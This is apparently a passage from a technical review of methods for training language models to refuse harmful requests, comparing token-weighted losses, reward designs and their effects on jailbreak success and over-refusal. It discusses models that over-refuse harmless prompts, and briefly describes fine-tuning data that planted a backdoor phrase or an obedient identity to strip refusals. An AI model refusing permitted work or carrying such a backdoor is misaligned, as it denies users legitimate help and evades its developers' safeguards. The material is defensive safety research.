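Their internal comparisons are cleaner because the data stay the same. When the program removed only the latest direction in each round, ASR on Gemma2-2B was about five times as high, at nearly the same rate of compliance with harmless prompts. On Llama3-8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised ASR on direct harmful requests from 0% to 1%, compared with 97% for the version trained with one removal at a time. The finished model had already been trained to refuse with these directions removed, so the 1% mostly confirms that the training worked. The 97% is more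 informative, because that version had also been through ten rounds and learned several directions that could each trigger refusals, yet it almost entirely stopped refusing once all of them were removed.

Coalson and Hong also varied λ, the weight on the harmless prompts, for Gemma2-2B. With λ at 0, the model answered only 40.8% of harmless prompts, and four attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on average. With λ at 2, it answered 94.5%, and the attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time. Most of the change occurred between λ = 0 and λ = 1, the value they chose. Even when refusals no longer depend on a single direction, a model trained only to refuse still refuses most harmless requests. In this case, a moderate weight on harmless prompts corrected that with little loss of safety.

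## Weighting individual tokens and parts of a response

Cross-entropy gives every token of a refusal the same weight, although only a few tokens determine whether the model refuses and the rest are explanation or advice. In the training data of Zhao and colleagues, one reply to a request for help breaking into a car has the refusal in its first sentence, followed by a recommendation to contact locksmiths, car dealerships and insurance companies. A developer could give more weight to the tokens that determine refusal, but needs a way to find them.

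### W-DOOR's token weights

W-DOOR finds them by comparing two models. It keeps the two parts of DOOR, cross-entropy on the refusal and a separate penalty on the harmful answer, and multiplies the cross-entropy of each refusal token by

wₜ = [p_safe(yₜ) ÷ p_ref(yₜ)]^(1/τ)

Here p_safe is the token's probability under a model that has already had safety training, p_ref is its probability under the reference model, and τ is a setting, which was 5 in the main experiments. A token that is 32 times more likely under the safety-trained model than under the reference model then gets a weight of 32^(1/5) = 2. A token that is equally likely under both gets 1, and one that is 32 times less likely under the safety-trained model gets ½.

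The fifth root keeps the weights close together. Since no probability exceeds 1, a token with a reference probability of 0.05 can't get a weight above 20^(1/5), or about 1.8. A token would need to be 100,000 times more likely under the safety-trained model than under the reference model to get a weight of 10.

When a refusal follows a harmful beginning, words that switch the response to a refusal, such as "cannot", get large weights. For ordinary refusals, Zhao and colleagues found that most of the large weights fell on words with little bearing on the refusal. Even after harmful beginnings, the weights were noisy, possibly because the reference model had little exposure to text like the training data. Ratios of small probabilities are also unstable. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the other 0.0032, its weight is 2, although neither model is likely to produce it.

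The safety-trained model in these experiments was produced with DPO, the loss that Zhao and colleagues wanted to improve on. They found that DPO made refusal tokens after a harmful beginning less likely, on average, than in the original model. If the model that supplies the weights has the same flaw, the typical weight is below 1, and W-DOOR reduces the weight on most refusal tokens, but not on the few that DPO made more likely. This fits their explanation that W-DOOR beats DOOR because it puts less weight on unimportant tokens. For this to work, the DPO model has to rank the tokens sensibly, even if it doesn't refuse well. If likelihood displacement has made an important refusal word less likely, W-DOOR will give that word too little weight throughout training.

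### What weighting adds to DOOR

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs on 400 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and 400 examples from Alpaca. AutoDAN, like GCG, is an automated search for jailbreaks, and HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense. All figures are in %:

| Test | Llama, DOOR | Llama, W-DOOR | Gemma, DOOR | Gemma, W-DOOR |
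|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, harmful opening supplied | 5.5 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ASR, multi-turn attack | 48.9 | 44.7 | 52.5 | 34.7 |
| ASR, GCG | 9.3 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| ASR, AutoDAN | 9.5 | 8.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 56.5 | 57.3 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
| XSTest refusals | 40.7 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.0 |

The improvement on the multi-turn test is 4 of 94 conversations for Llama and about 18 of 100 for Gemma. The Gemma result is harder to attribute to chance. W-DOOR also seemed to get more robust as conversations got longer, while the other methods generally got weaker. But only four of the Llama conversations had more than seven turns. Results on GCG and AutoDAN hardly changed. The researchers had optimised both attacks against the original models and reused the prompts on the trained ones, so we don't know how well W-DOOR would resist an attack optimised against it.

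The token weights may not account for the whole improvement, because the published formula for W-DOOR also changes the penalty on harmful answers. DOOR applies the NPO penalty to the probability of the whole answer, while W-DOOR applies it to each token separately. If each token of a 200-token harmful answer becomes 10% less likely, and β is 0.5 as in these experiments, the weight of DOOR's penalty drops to about 0.00005, but W-DOOR's penalty on each token still has a weight of 0.97. W-DOOR therefore keeps making the harmful answer less likely long after DOOR has nearly stopped. If the code follows the formulas, this could explain why W-DOOR suppressed the later tokens of harmful answers more effectively, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the weights on refusal tokens.

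They also tried other values of τ, a sigmoid in place of the power, and a jailbroken model as the reference. None of these changes made much difference to ASR when a harmful opening was supplied. This is convenient for developers who don't want to tune the weights, but it's unclear how much the exact weights matter. Testing a version of W-DOOR with every refusal token weighted at 1 would help answer that.

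The over-refusal figures are odd. Refusals on XSTest rose from 40.7% to 44.0% for both models, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Zhao and colleagues describe the test as 350 safe prompts, but XSTest has only 250. Llama refused 40.9% of the prompts even before this training, whereas the original models in Coalson and Hong's comparison answered 92.4% of safe prompts. The test may have included some of XSTest's unsafe prompts, in which case part of the rise could be an improvement. If the rise is real over-refusal, Zhao and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Some of the harmful beginnings in the training data are so short that they contain nothing harmful, so the model is trained to switch to a refusal after harmless text, and the weights strengthen that tendency.

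On Gemma, most of the protection against harmful openings came in the first epoch. Over-refusal, measured on XSTest, did not increase over the ten epochs, and with W-DOOR it fell together with ASR. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that there is no clear trade-off between lowering ASR and avoiding over-refusal, and that further training can help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The shrinking gradient on refusals may also contribute, because the Alpaca examples, which have a coefficient of 0.8, continue to teach the model to answer after it has learned to refuse the training requests. Even so, W-DOOR's final over-refusal rate on Gemma was higher than both DOOR's and the original model's 42.2%.

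### W-DOOR on a larger dataset

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, used W-DOOR as a baseline for a method of their own, which restricts safety updates to directions that should leave general abilities unchanged. They trained two instruction-tuned models on PKU-SafeRLHF, with these results for W-DOOR (in %):

| Test | Llama3-8B, before | Llama3-8B, W-DOOR | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, W-DOOR |
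|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench ASR | 7.5 | 2.8 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench ASR | 34.2 | 30.5 | 41.9 | 15.0 |
| JailbreakBench ASR | 2.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8 | 62.5 | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.4 | 71.1 | 81.7 | 57.9 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 27.6 | 20.1 | 74.8 | 37.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 96.2 | 91.6 | 94.4 | 76.0 |

W-DOOR made Qwen much safer on two of the three safety tests shown, but halved its score on the harder mathematics problems. The original W-DOOR experiments probably wouldn't have detected this loss, because they measured ability only with MMLU and HellaSwag, both multiple-choice tests. Qwen's MMLU score fell by less than two points here as well.

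The settings may have contributed to the damage. Niu and colleagues took them from W-DOOR's published code, which its creators had used with 400 harmful requests, and applied them to a dataset of about 27,000 examples. Their comparison doesn't include DOOR without token weights, so it can't show whether the weights, the penalty on harmful answers or the amount of training caused the damage. Training Qwen with DPO on the same dataset's safety labels barely reduced its mathematical ability, but it didn't make the model safer either. Its HarmBench ASR was 18.3%.

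### Weighting the reasoning and the answer

If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a developer can weight the reasoning and the answer separately instead of weighting single tokens. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) first trained models to reason before answering, using SFT on 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 Alpaca examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. About 15% of the remaining harmful responses had safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer, or the reverse. Standard DPO adds both parts into one margin, so it can't direct the correction to the part that went wrong.

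Alignment-Weighted DPO (AW-DPO) computes a separate DPO loss for each part, counting only the tokens of that part, and combines them:

L = w_r × L_DPO(reasoning) + w_a × L_DPO(answer)

To set the weights, Hu and colleagues had the model write five responses to each harmful prompt, and GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole response from 0 to 1. They paired responses whose overall scores were more than 0.5 apart. If d_r and d_a are the differences between the rejected and the chosen response in the scores for reasoning and answer, then

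w_r = d_r ÷ (d_r + d_a) and w_a = d_a ÷ (d_r + d_a)

Suppose the rejected response scores 0.3 for its reasoning and 0.8 for its answer, and the chosen one scores 0.1 and 0. The weights are the differences, 0.2 and 0.8, so most of the correction goes to the answer. If both responses reason equally safely, the reasoning gets no weight.

The formula works less well when the chosen response has the more harmful reasoning, because the reasoning can then get a negative weight. For example, if the reasoning and answer score 0.4 and 0 in the chosen response and 0.2 and 0.9 in the rejected one, their weights are −0.29 and 1.29. The negative weight makes training favour the rejected response's reasoning, which is reasonable because it is safer. But a DPO loss with its sign reversed has no lower limit, and its gradient weight grows as training succeeds, as with gradient ascent. The published formula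 has no safeguard against this.

Hu and colleagues tested the models on SORRY-Bench's plain requests and 20 rewritten versions, and measured general ability with MMLU (all in %):

| Base model | ASR, SFT with reasoning | ASR, DPO | ASR, AW-DPO | MMLU, SFT with reasoning | MMLU, DPO | MMLU, AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.6 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 44.1 | 41.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.5 |
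| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 55.4 | 41.5 | 54.7 |

AW-DPO had the lowest ASR on all four models, but the DPO column isn't a fair comparison because the DPO models started from SFT without written reasoning and trained on different preference pairs. Adding reasoning to the SFT data by itself cut ASR on Llama-2 from 26.0% to 7.6%. The MMLU scores and standard deviations for DPO are also identical to two decimal places on Llama-2 and Mistral, so one of the two entries may be a mistake.

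Hu and colleagues also compared AW-DPO with standard DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same data. ASR was 0.81% with AW-DPO and 1.83% with DPO, and MMLU scores were 58.3% and 57.7%. About four fifths of the gap in ASR came from the four versions of the requests written in ciphers and codes, where ASR was 0.11% with AW-DPO and 4.32% with DPO. Without them, the averages would be about 0.98% and 1.24%. This makes the gap hard to interpret, because compliance with an encoded request also depends on whether the model can decode it.

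No run gave the reasoning and the answer equal weights, so the effect of unequal weights can't be separated from the effect of splitting the loss, which changes training even when the weights are equal. Suppose the reasoning has a margin of 40 and the answer has a margin of 0, with β at 0.2 as in these experiments. Standard DPO adds the margins, so its gradient weight is only 0.0003 and it practically stops correcting the answer. With separate losses, the answer's gradient weight is 0.5 before multiplying by w_a. Separate losses might therefore provide most of AW-DPO's advantage, with GPT-4o's scores contributing little.

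Those scores are not very stable. When Hu and colleagues reworded the instructions to GPT-4o, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.91 for answers, but only 0.67 for whole responses, whose scores determine the pairs, and 0.58 for reasoning. The weights may not need to be precise, though. Pairs and weights from Llama-2-7B also worked for the other three models, whose ASRs were between 1.7% and 3.1% after training.

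Multiplying both weights by the same factor, from 0.05 to 0.5, left ASR on Llama-3.2-3B between 0.57% and 0.69%. This is expected under Adam, which largely cancels a constant factor on the whole loss. ASR varied much more with the learning rate. It was 7.6% at the lowest rate tested, 0.6% at the best, and 6.9% at the highest, where the MMLU score also fell to 26.1%, about what guessing would achieve.

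Hu and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, but their model may over-refuse because all the prompts in their preference data were harmful. When Lim and colleagues used DPO with only harmful prompts, their model refused 69.4% of safe prompts. MMLU wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem, since its questions rarely resemble harmful requests.

### Protecting the first tokens during later fine-tuning

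Qi and colleagues also weight tokens individually, but to preserve refusals rather than teach them. Their constrained loss is for fine-tuning a model that already refuses, when a customer wants to adapt it to a new task. It limits how far the new data can change the first few tokens of a response, on which existing refusals largely depend.

For each token of the new training response, let changeₜ be the log-probability the model now gives it minus the log-probability the original safety-trained model gave it. The loss is

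L = −Σₜ (2 ÷ βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × changeₜ)

and its gradient is that of cross-entropy with each token's term multiplied by

2σ(−βₜ × changeₜ)

This weight is 1 at the start and falls as the token becomes likelier than it was originally. A larger βₜ makes it fall sooner. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest, which gives these weights:

| How much likelier the token has become | First token | Tokens 2 to 5 | Later tokens |
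|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 100 times | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

If the new data contain harmful answers beginning with "Sure, here is", training can soon do little more to make that opening more likely, but the model can still adapt almost freely on the later tokens.

For the same reason, the loss would be a poor choice for teaching refusals to a model that lacks them. The opening of a refusal has to become much more likely, and the constraint would resist that change. If the second token's probability had to rise from 0.05 to 0.95, its weight would fall to about 0.006 by the time it reached 0.95.

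Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmful datasets and three harmless ones. One harmful dataset trained the model to see itself as absolutely obedient, and another planted a backdoor, a phrase that makes the model comply. They ran both losses with and without a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. ASR afterwards was as follows (in %):

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warm-up |
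|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Obedient identity | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, with the phrase | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

On harmful data, the constrained loss with a warm-up protects refusals far better than a warm-up alone. The constraint needs the warm-up because every weight starts at 1, so the first steps are the same as in ordinary training and can break the refusals before the weights have fallen. On the harmless data, the warm-up alone provided nearly all the protection. The paper's main comparison is between the constrained loss with a warm-up and the ordinary loss without one, which makes the constraint look more useful for ordinary customers than it probably is.

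The constraint also made the model learn school mathematics less well. With a warm-up, accuracy was 37.4% under the constrained loss and 41.6% under the ordinary one. On each of the other two harmless tasks, the two losses gave scores within two points of each other. Applying the same βₜ to every token worked less well than varying it by position. With βₜ at 0.1, ASR after training on harmful answers was 86.2%. With βₜ at 2, ASR was 0.5%, but the model learned the new tasks less well. It scored 92.6% on database queries and 42.5% on dialogue summaries, compared with 98.5% and 50.1% when βₜ varied by position. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before the fine-tuning.

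Only someone who controls the fine-tuning can impose this loss. It could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models through an online service, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can train with ordinary cross-entropy instead.

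## Reward weights in reinforcement learning for refusal

Supervised fine-tuning and preference losses use responses supplied in advance. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The data contain no target refusals, so a developer cannot give refusals more weight by multiplying their loss. The developer instead sets the rewards for a refusal, a helpful answer and a harmful answer, and the differences between these rewards determine how strongly training favors refusal.

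### Learning from sampled responses

In the simplest form of RL, a sampled response y with reward R changes the model's parameters in the direction

(R − b) × ∇log p(y | x)

where b is a baseline, often the average reward for that request. This is the supervised update with R − b as its weight. A response that scores below average has a negative weight, so training makes it less likely.

Because the model has to produce a response before the reward can act on it, rare responses have little influence. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability p and otherwise complies. The average push on the refusal's score is

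p × (1 − p) × (reward for refusing − reward for complying)

whereas cross-entropy on a supplied refusal pushes with 1 − p. If p is 0.05 and the rewards differ by 1, RL pushes with 0.0475 and cross-entropy with 0.95. With eight samples per request, about two thirds of the groups would contain no refusal at all. This is a good reason to run supervised fine-tuning first. The same factor makes RL safer than gradient ascent as a way of suppressing harmful answers, since the push fades as the model stops producing them.

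### How the penalty moves the refusal threshold

Suppose a model can't tell whether a request is harmful, and the probability that it is harmful is q. Answering earns 1 point if the request is harmless and costs C points if it is harmful. Refusing earns nothing in either case. The expected reward for answering is (1 − q) − q × C, so refusing pays when

q > 1 ÷ (1 + C)

If refusing a harmless request also costs v points, the threshold becomes (1 + v) ÷ (1 + v + C):

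| Penalty for a harmful answer, C | 1 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse above this q, no penalty for over-refusal | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Refuse above this q, over-refusal costs 1 point | 67% | 33% | 18% | 10% | 2% |

With a penalty C of 99 for complying with a harmful request and no penalty for over-refusal, the best policy is to refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. This policy would refuse many harmless requests. Rewarding correct refusals has the same effect as raising C by the size of the reward.

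The mix of training requests also affects the threshold. Since q is the share of harmful requests among those the model can't tell apart, doubling the number of harmful ones changes the threshold as much as doubling C would. Adding harmful requests is the RL counterpart of giving refusals a larger share of supervised data.

Most RL methods for language models also subtract β times the KL divergence from a reference model, to stop the model from changing too much. The rewards' absolute size then matters as well as their ratio. Nguyen and colleagues give the best policy under a fixed penalty C for unsafe responses:

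best probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp[(helpfulness − C × unsafe) ÷ β]

where "unsafe" is 0 or 1. If β is 0.1, a penalty of 1 makes an unsafe response about 22,000 times less likely relative to an equally helpful safe one. If β is 1, the factor is only 2.7. A published penalty therefore means little without the value of β.

### Safe RLHF's adaptive weight

A developer who doesn't know which penalty to choose can set an acceptable level of harm and let training find the penalty. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *Safe RLHF*. They trained a reward model on crowdworkers' comparisons of responses for helpfulness, and a cost model on separate comparisons for harmlessness. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below the chosen limit.

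A multiplier λ enforces the limit. The reward has the weight 1 ÷ (1 + λ) in each update and the cost has the weight λ ÷ (1 + λ). After each update, λ changes according to

ln λ (new) = ln λ (old) + α × λ (old) × (average cost − limit)

so it rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. With α at 0.04, as in the later rounds of training, suppose λ starts at 1 and the average cost stays 2 above the limit. After ten updates λ is about 4.0, and the cost's share of the weight has risen from 50% to 80%. If the average cost stays 2 below the limit instead, λ falls only to 0.55 and the share to 35%. The λ on the right-hand side causes this asymmetry, which makes the method quick to react to harm and slow to relax.

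Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The share of harmful responses on their own test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful. The improvement can't all be attributed to the adaptive weight, because the researchers also searched for new attacks before the second and third rounds and added them to the training prompts.

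In the first round, they also trained models with fixed weights, using reward − ν × cost with ν at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Extreme values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but the adaptive version was still better on helpfulness and harmlessness combined, according to GPT-4's judgements.

In principle, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should have the same optimum, so the adaptive method may help mostly by finding a good value without a search. A finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have found a fixed weight that performed as well. The developer also still has to choose a limit, which Dai and colleagues lowered from 0 to −3 after the first round. But a limit is easier to interpret than a weight because it refers to a measured outcome.

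A model can meet a limit on average cost even if some of its responses are very harmful. If 90% of responses have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3. Dai and colleagues started from a limit on every response but replaced it with a limit on the average because RL can't easily guarantee that every response will comply. The multiplier also depends on the cost model, which gave the wrong safe-or-harmful label to about 15% of test responses in the later rounds.

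The later *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update rule to models that accept images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors with stricter constraints than a limit on average cost. HC-RLHF requires the safety constraint to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO drops RL and builds a fixed penalty into a preference loss.

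### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI published a different way of setting the weights in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break the desired behaviour into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "complies with the request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

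R = helpfulness reward + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + … + wₙ × φₙ

Each φ is one of these probabilities, or the probability that the response belongs to a broader class such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". The desirable statements depend on the request, so the rules reward refusing a request for criminal advice and penalise refusing a harmless one. The helpfulness reward comes from a model trained on comparisons that contain no unsafe requests.

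Mu and colleagues fit the weights before RL begins. For each of about 6,700 safety-related conversations, they generate four responses whose correct order follows from the rules. For every pair in which response a should rank above response b, they minimise

max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

The loss is zero once response a scores at least 1 point higher than the other response. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 0.2 to a good refusal and 1.7 to a harmful answer. To bring the loss to zero, the rules must add at least 2.5 points more to the refusal than to the harmful answer, 1.5 to cancel the deficit and 1 for the margin. Fitting therefore makes the rules roughly strong enough to correct the helpfulness model's mistakes. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 conversations per category were enough for a low error rate.

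They also tried weights set by hand, from +1 for an ideal response down to −1 for one with disallowed content, and the same weights multiplied by ten. The results for a medium-sized model were as follows (in %). The appendix seems to have the headings for safety and over-refusal swapped in these rows, so the table follows the paper's description of the results:

| Reward | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
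|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Human safety comparisons | 99.3 | 75.3 | 93.8 |
| Rules, fitted weights | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |
| Rules, hand-set weights | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| Rules, hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 |

Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten made the model somewhat safer and increased over-refusal by a similar amount, even though the penalty for over-refusal also grew tenfold. The helpfulness reward, which presumably favours answering, stayed the same size, so it did relatively less to discourage refusal. The model's grading errors also counted for ten times as much.

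Human evaluators judged 97.3% of responses safe from a model about the size of GPT-4 trained with the rules, and 100% from one trained with human safety comparisons. The first model answered 97.0% of harmless requests and the second answered 84.7%. The evaluators belonged to the research team but didn't know which model had written each response. Only 70 of the requests called for a firm refusal.

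A model trained on the human comparisons initially refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless training requests included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored over-refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety data made up just 1% of its training set. Mu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding bad refusals to all the harmless requests, and the results in the table come from the corrected version. Haldar and colleagues' compliance-refusal pairs also mark refusals of harmless requests as bad, but for training with a preference loss.

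Two ablations varied the training requests instead of the weights. When the model saw more of the safety-related requests during RL, safety improved, over-refusal rose slightly, and the style of refusals improved most. Changing the ratio of requests that call for refusal to requests that call for an answer produced a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal, as expected from the worked example. The main experiments used equal numbers of the two kinds of request.

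The ratio also affected the gentler refusals meant for people who mention self-harm. The model was poor at these when requests calling for them were only about a quarter as common as requests it should answer. Making the two equally common improved these refusals without harming the other safety measures. Larger graders reduced over-refusal while safety stayed about constant. The smallest grader judged the statements correctly only 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest.

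### Safe-completions

Rule-based rewards still depend on first classifying whether a request calls for a refusal. In 2025, OpenAI switched to a reward based on the response itself, which it used to train GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with classifying requests, using two versions of a question about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, fully answered a neutral wording but refused a slightly more suspicious one that asked for the same information.

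The new reward is

r = h × s

Here s measures how well the response complies with the content policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. It is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it declines with a good explanation and useful alternatives. Invented scores for four responses to a risky technical question show how the product differs from a weighted sum:

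| Response | h | s | h × s | h + 0.3 × s | h + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

Adding the helpfulness and safety scores favours responses with too much detail when safety has a low weight. Multiplying the scores favours general guidance without any weight to tune, because a safety score of zero makes the product zero however helpful the response is.

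A weakness of the product is that a dangerous answer scores only slightly worse than a bare refusal. Suppose a full answer has h = 1 and the safety grader will give it either 0 or 1. Answering has a higher expected reward than a bare refusal until the probability of a zero reaches 90%, but the threshold falls to 40% if the alternative is general guidance. The reward therefore discourages risky answers only if the model has learned a helpful way to decline. Yuan and colleagues' supervised stage teaches this first, with examples of direct answers, partial answers and refusals that offer alternatives.

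They compared the approach with refusal training using two pairs of models. The models in the first, controlled pair had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other training data. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each.

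In the controlled pair, the new method improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on clearly malicious ones, except for a small decline on requests about illegal activity. Among safe responses, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

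External reviewers then compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Measure | Refusal training, controlled | Safe-completions, controlled | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, automated graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts stayed the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

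The human results make it unlikely that the gains are only an artefact of OpenAI's graders. The helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3, and the model is trained with a reward for offering much the same things, so the large rise in helpfulness on malicious requests is less impressive than it looks. The controlled comparison changed both the supervised examples and the reward, so it can't show how much the product formula contributes.

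### Reinforcement learning after safety mid-training

A reward can also work better if the model has already learned about harm. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between the initial training on general text and the later training on instructions. The model writes structured notes and reasoning about roughly 185,000 requests, 23% of them unsafe, and a judge model filters the results. The model then trains on the about 200 million tokens that remain, with cross-entropy loss on every token, including those in the request.

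For Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, this stage alone reduced average ASR from 30.4%, 34.1% and 25.4% to 8.4%, 6.6% and 4.9%. The gains lasted through supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples, even when these included no safety data. These are the ASRs for the 4-billion-parameter model (in %):

| Before fine-tuning | Half safety data | Only safety data | No safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
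| Base model | 10.8 | 9.9 | 13.6 |
| Base model with safety mid-training | 5.5 | 4.5 | 7.6 |

The RL runs used 5,000 requests and GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each request, here eight, and compares their rewards. The judge model used a five-point scale to score responses to safety requests for safety and helpfulness, and responses to general requests for task performance. After RL on a balanced mix of safety and general requests, the mid-trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 5.9 points higher on safety and 4.0 points higher on general ability than the base model given the same RL. Using only general requests, which gave no reward for safety, lowered the base model's safety score by 13.2 points compared with the balanced mix, but lowered the mid-trained model's by only 1.4 points.

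This suggests that the weight on refusals during RL matters less for a model that has already learned to recognise harm. But the mid-trained model had seen tens of thousands more unsafe requests than the base model, so the comparison doesn't show that mid-training is a better use of the same data. The RL comparison also measures general ability rather than over-refusal. In a separate test without RL, mid-training on unsafe requests alone brought ASR to zero but sharply increased over-refusal. A mix with 25% unsafe requests gave the best balance between the two.

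GRPO also complicates the choice of reward weights. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a group contains only refusals worth 1 point and harmful answers worth −C, the size of C doesn't affect the rescaled rewards. With three kinds of response, a large penalty for one can shrink the difference between the other two. Suppose a group has four helpful refusals worth 1 point, three bare refusals worth 0 and one harmful answer. With a penalty of 1 for the harmful answer, helpful refusals score about 1.4 higher than bare ones after rescaling. With a penalty of 10, they score only about 0.3 higher, so the model learns less about how to refuse well.

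### What laboratories disclose

The academic work on Safe RLHF is the most open, with published data, code, limits, starting multipliers and learning rates. OpenAI released code and example data for rule-based rewards and described how it fits the weights, but those experiments used a simplified example of a content policy, not one it applied to its products.

For GPT-5, OpenAI disclosed the form of the reward and the meaning of its two scores, but not how many safety requests the RL stage included, what share of the training they made up, or exactly how the grader converts the severity of a violation into a number. These choices have the same effect as explicit weights, since a grader that gives minor violations 0.2 instead of 0.7 makes the model much more cautious under the same formula. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports a preference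 for responses that comply with policy and are more helpful, but doesn't describe an explicit formula combining the two.

Academic papers can omit similar details. *Safety Mid-Training* gives the learning rate, the number of samples and the judge for its RL runs, but not the weight of safety relative to helpfulness in the judge's score. Without that weight, readers can't work out how likely harm had to be before refusing had a higher expected reward than complying.

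## What comparisons show about unseen harmful requests

Preference losses have mostly done better than plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmful requests from outside the training data, although they were often used with more or better-suited safety data. ORPO was the safest of the three methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared in September 2026, but Janiak, Moska and colleagues concluded in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) that it generalises worse than other preference methods. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the two papers compared ORPO with different alternatives.

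### ORPO and two kinds of SFT

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with ordinary SFT, with SFT on responses that reason about a request before answering or refusing it, and with ORPO, which adds a comparison of two responses to cross-entropy. The safety data came from BeaverTails. They then tested the models on two outside sets. One was 2,000 adversarial requests from WildJailbreak. The other was 420 StrongREJECT prompts in seven formats, including plain requests, role play and two simple encodings. They measured over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts (all figures in %):

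| Model and training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
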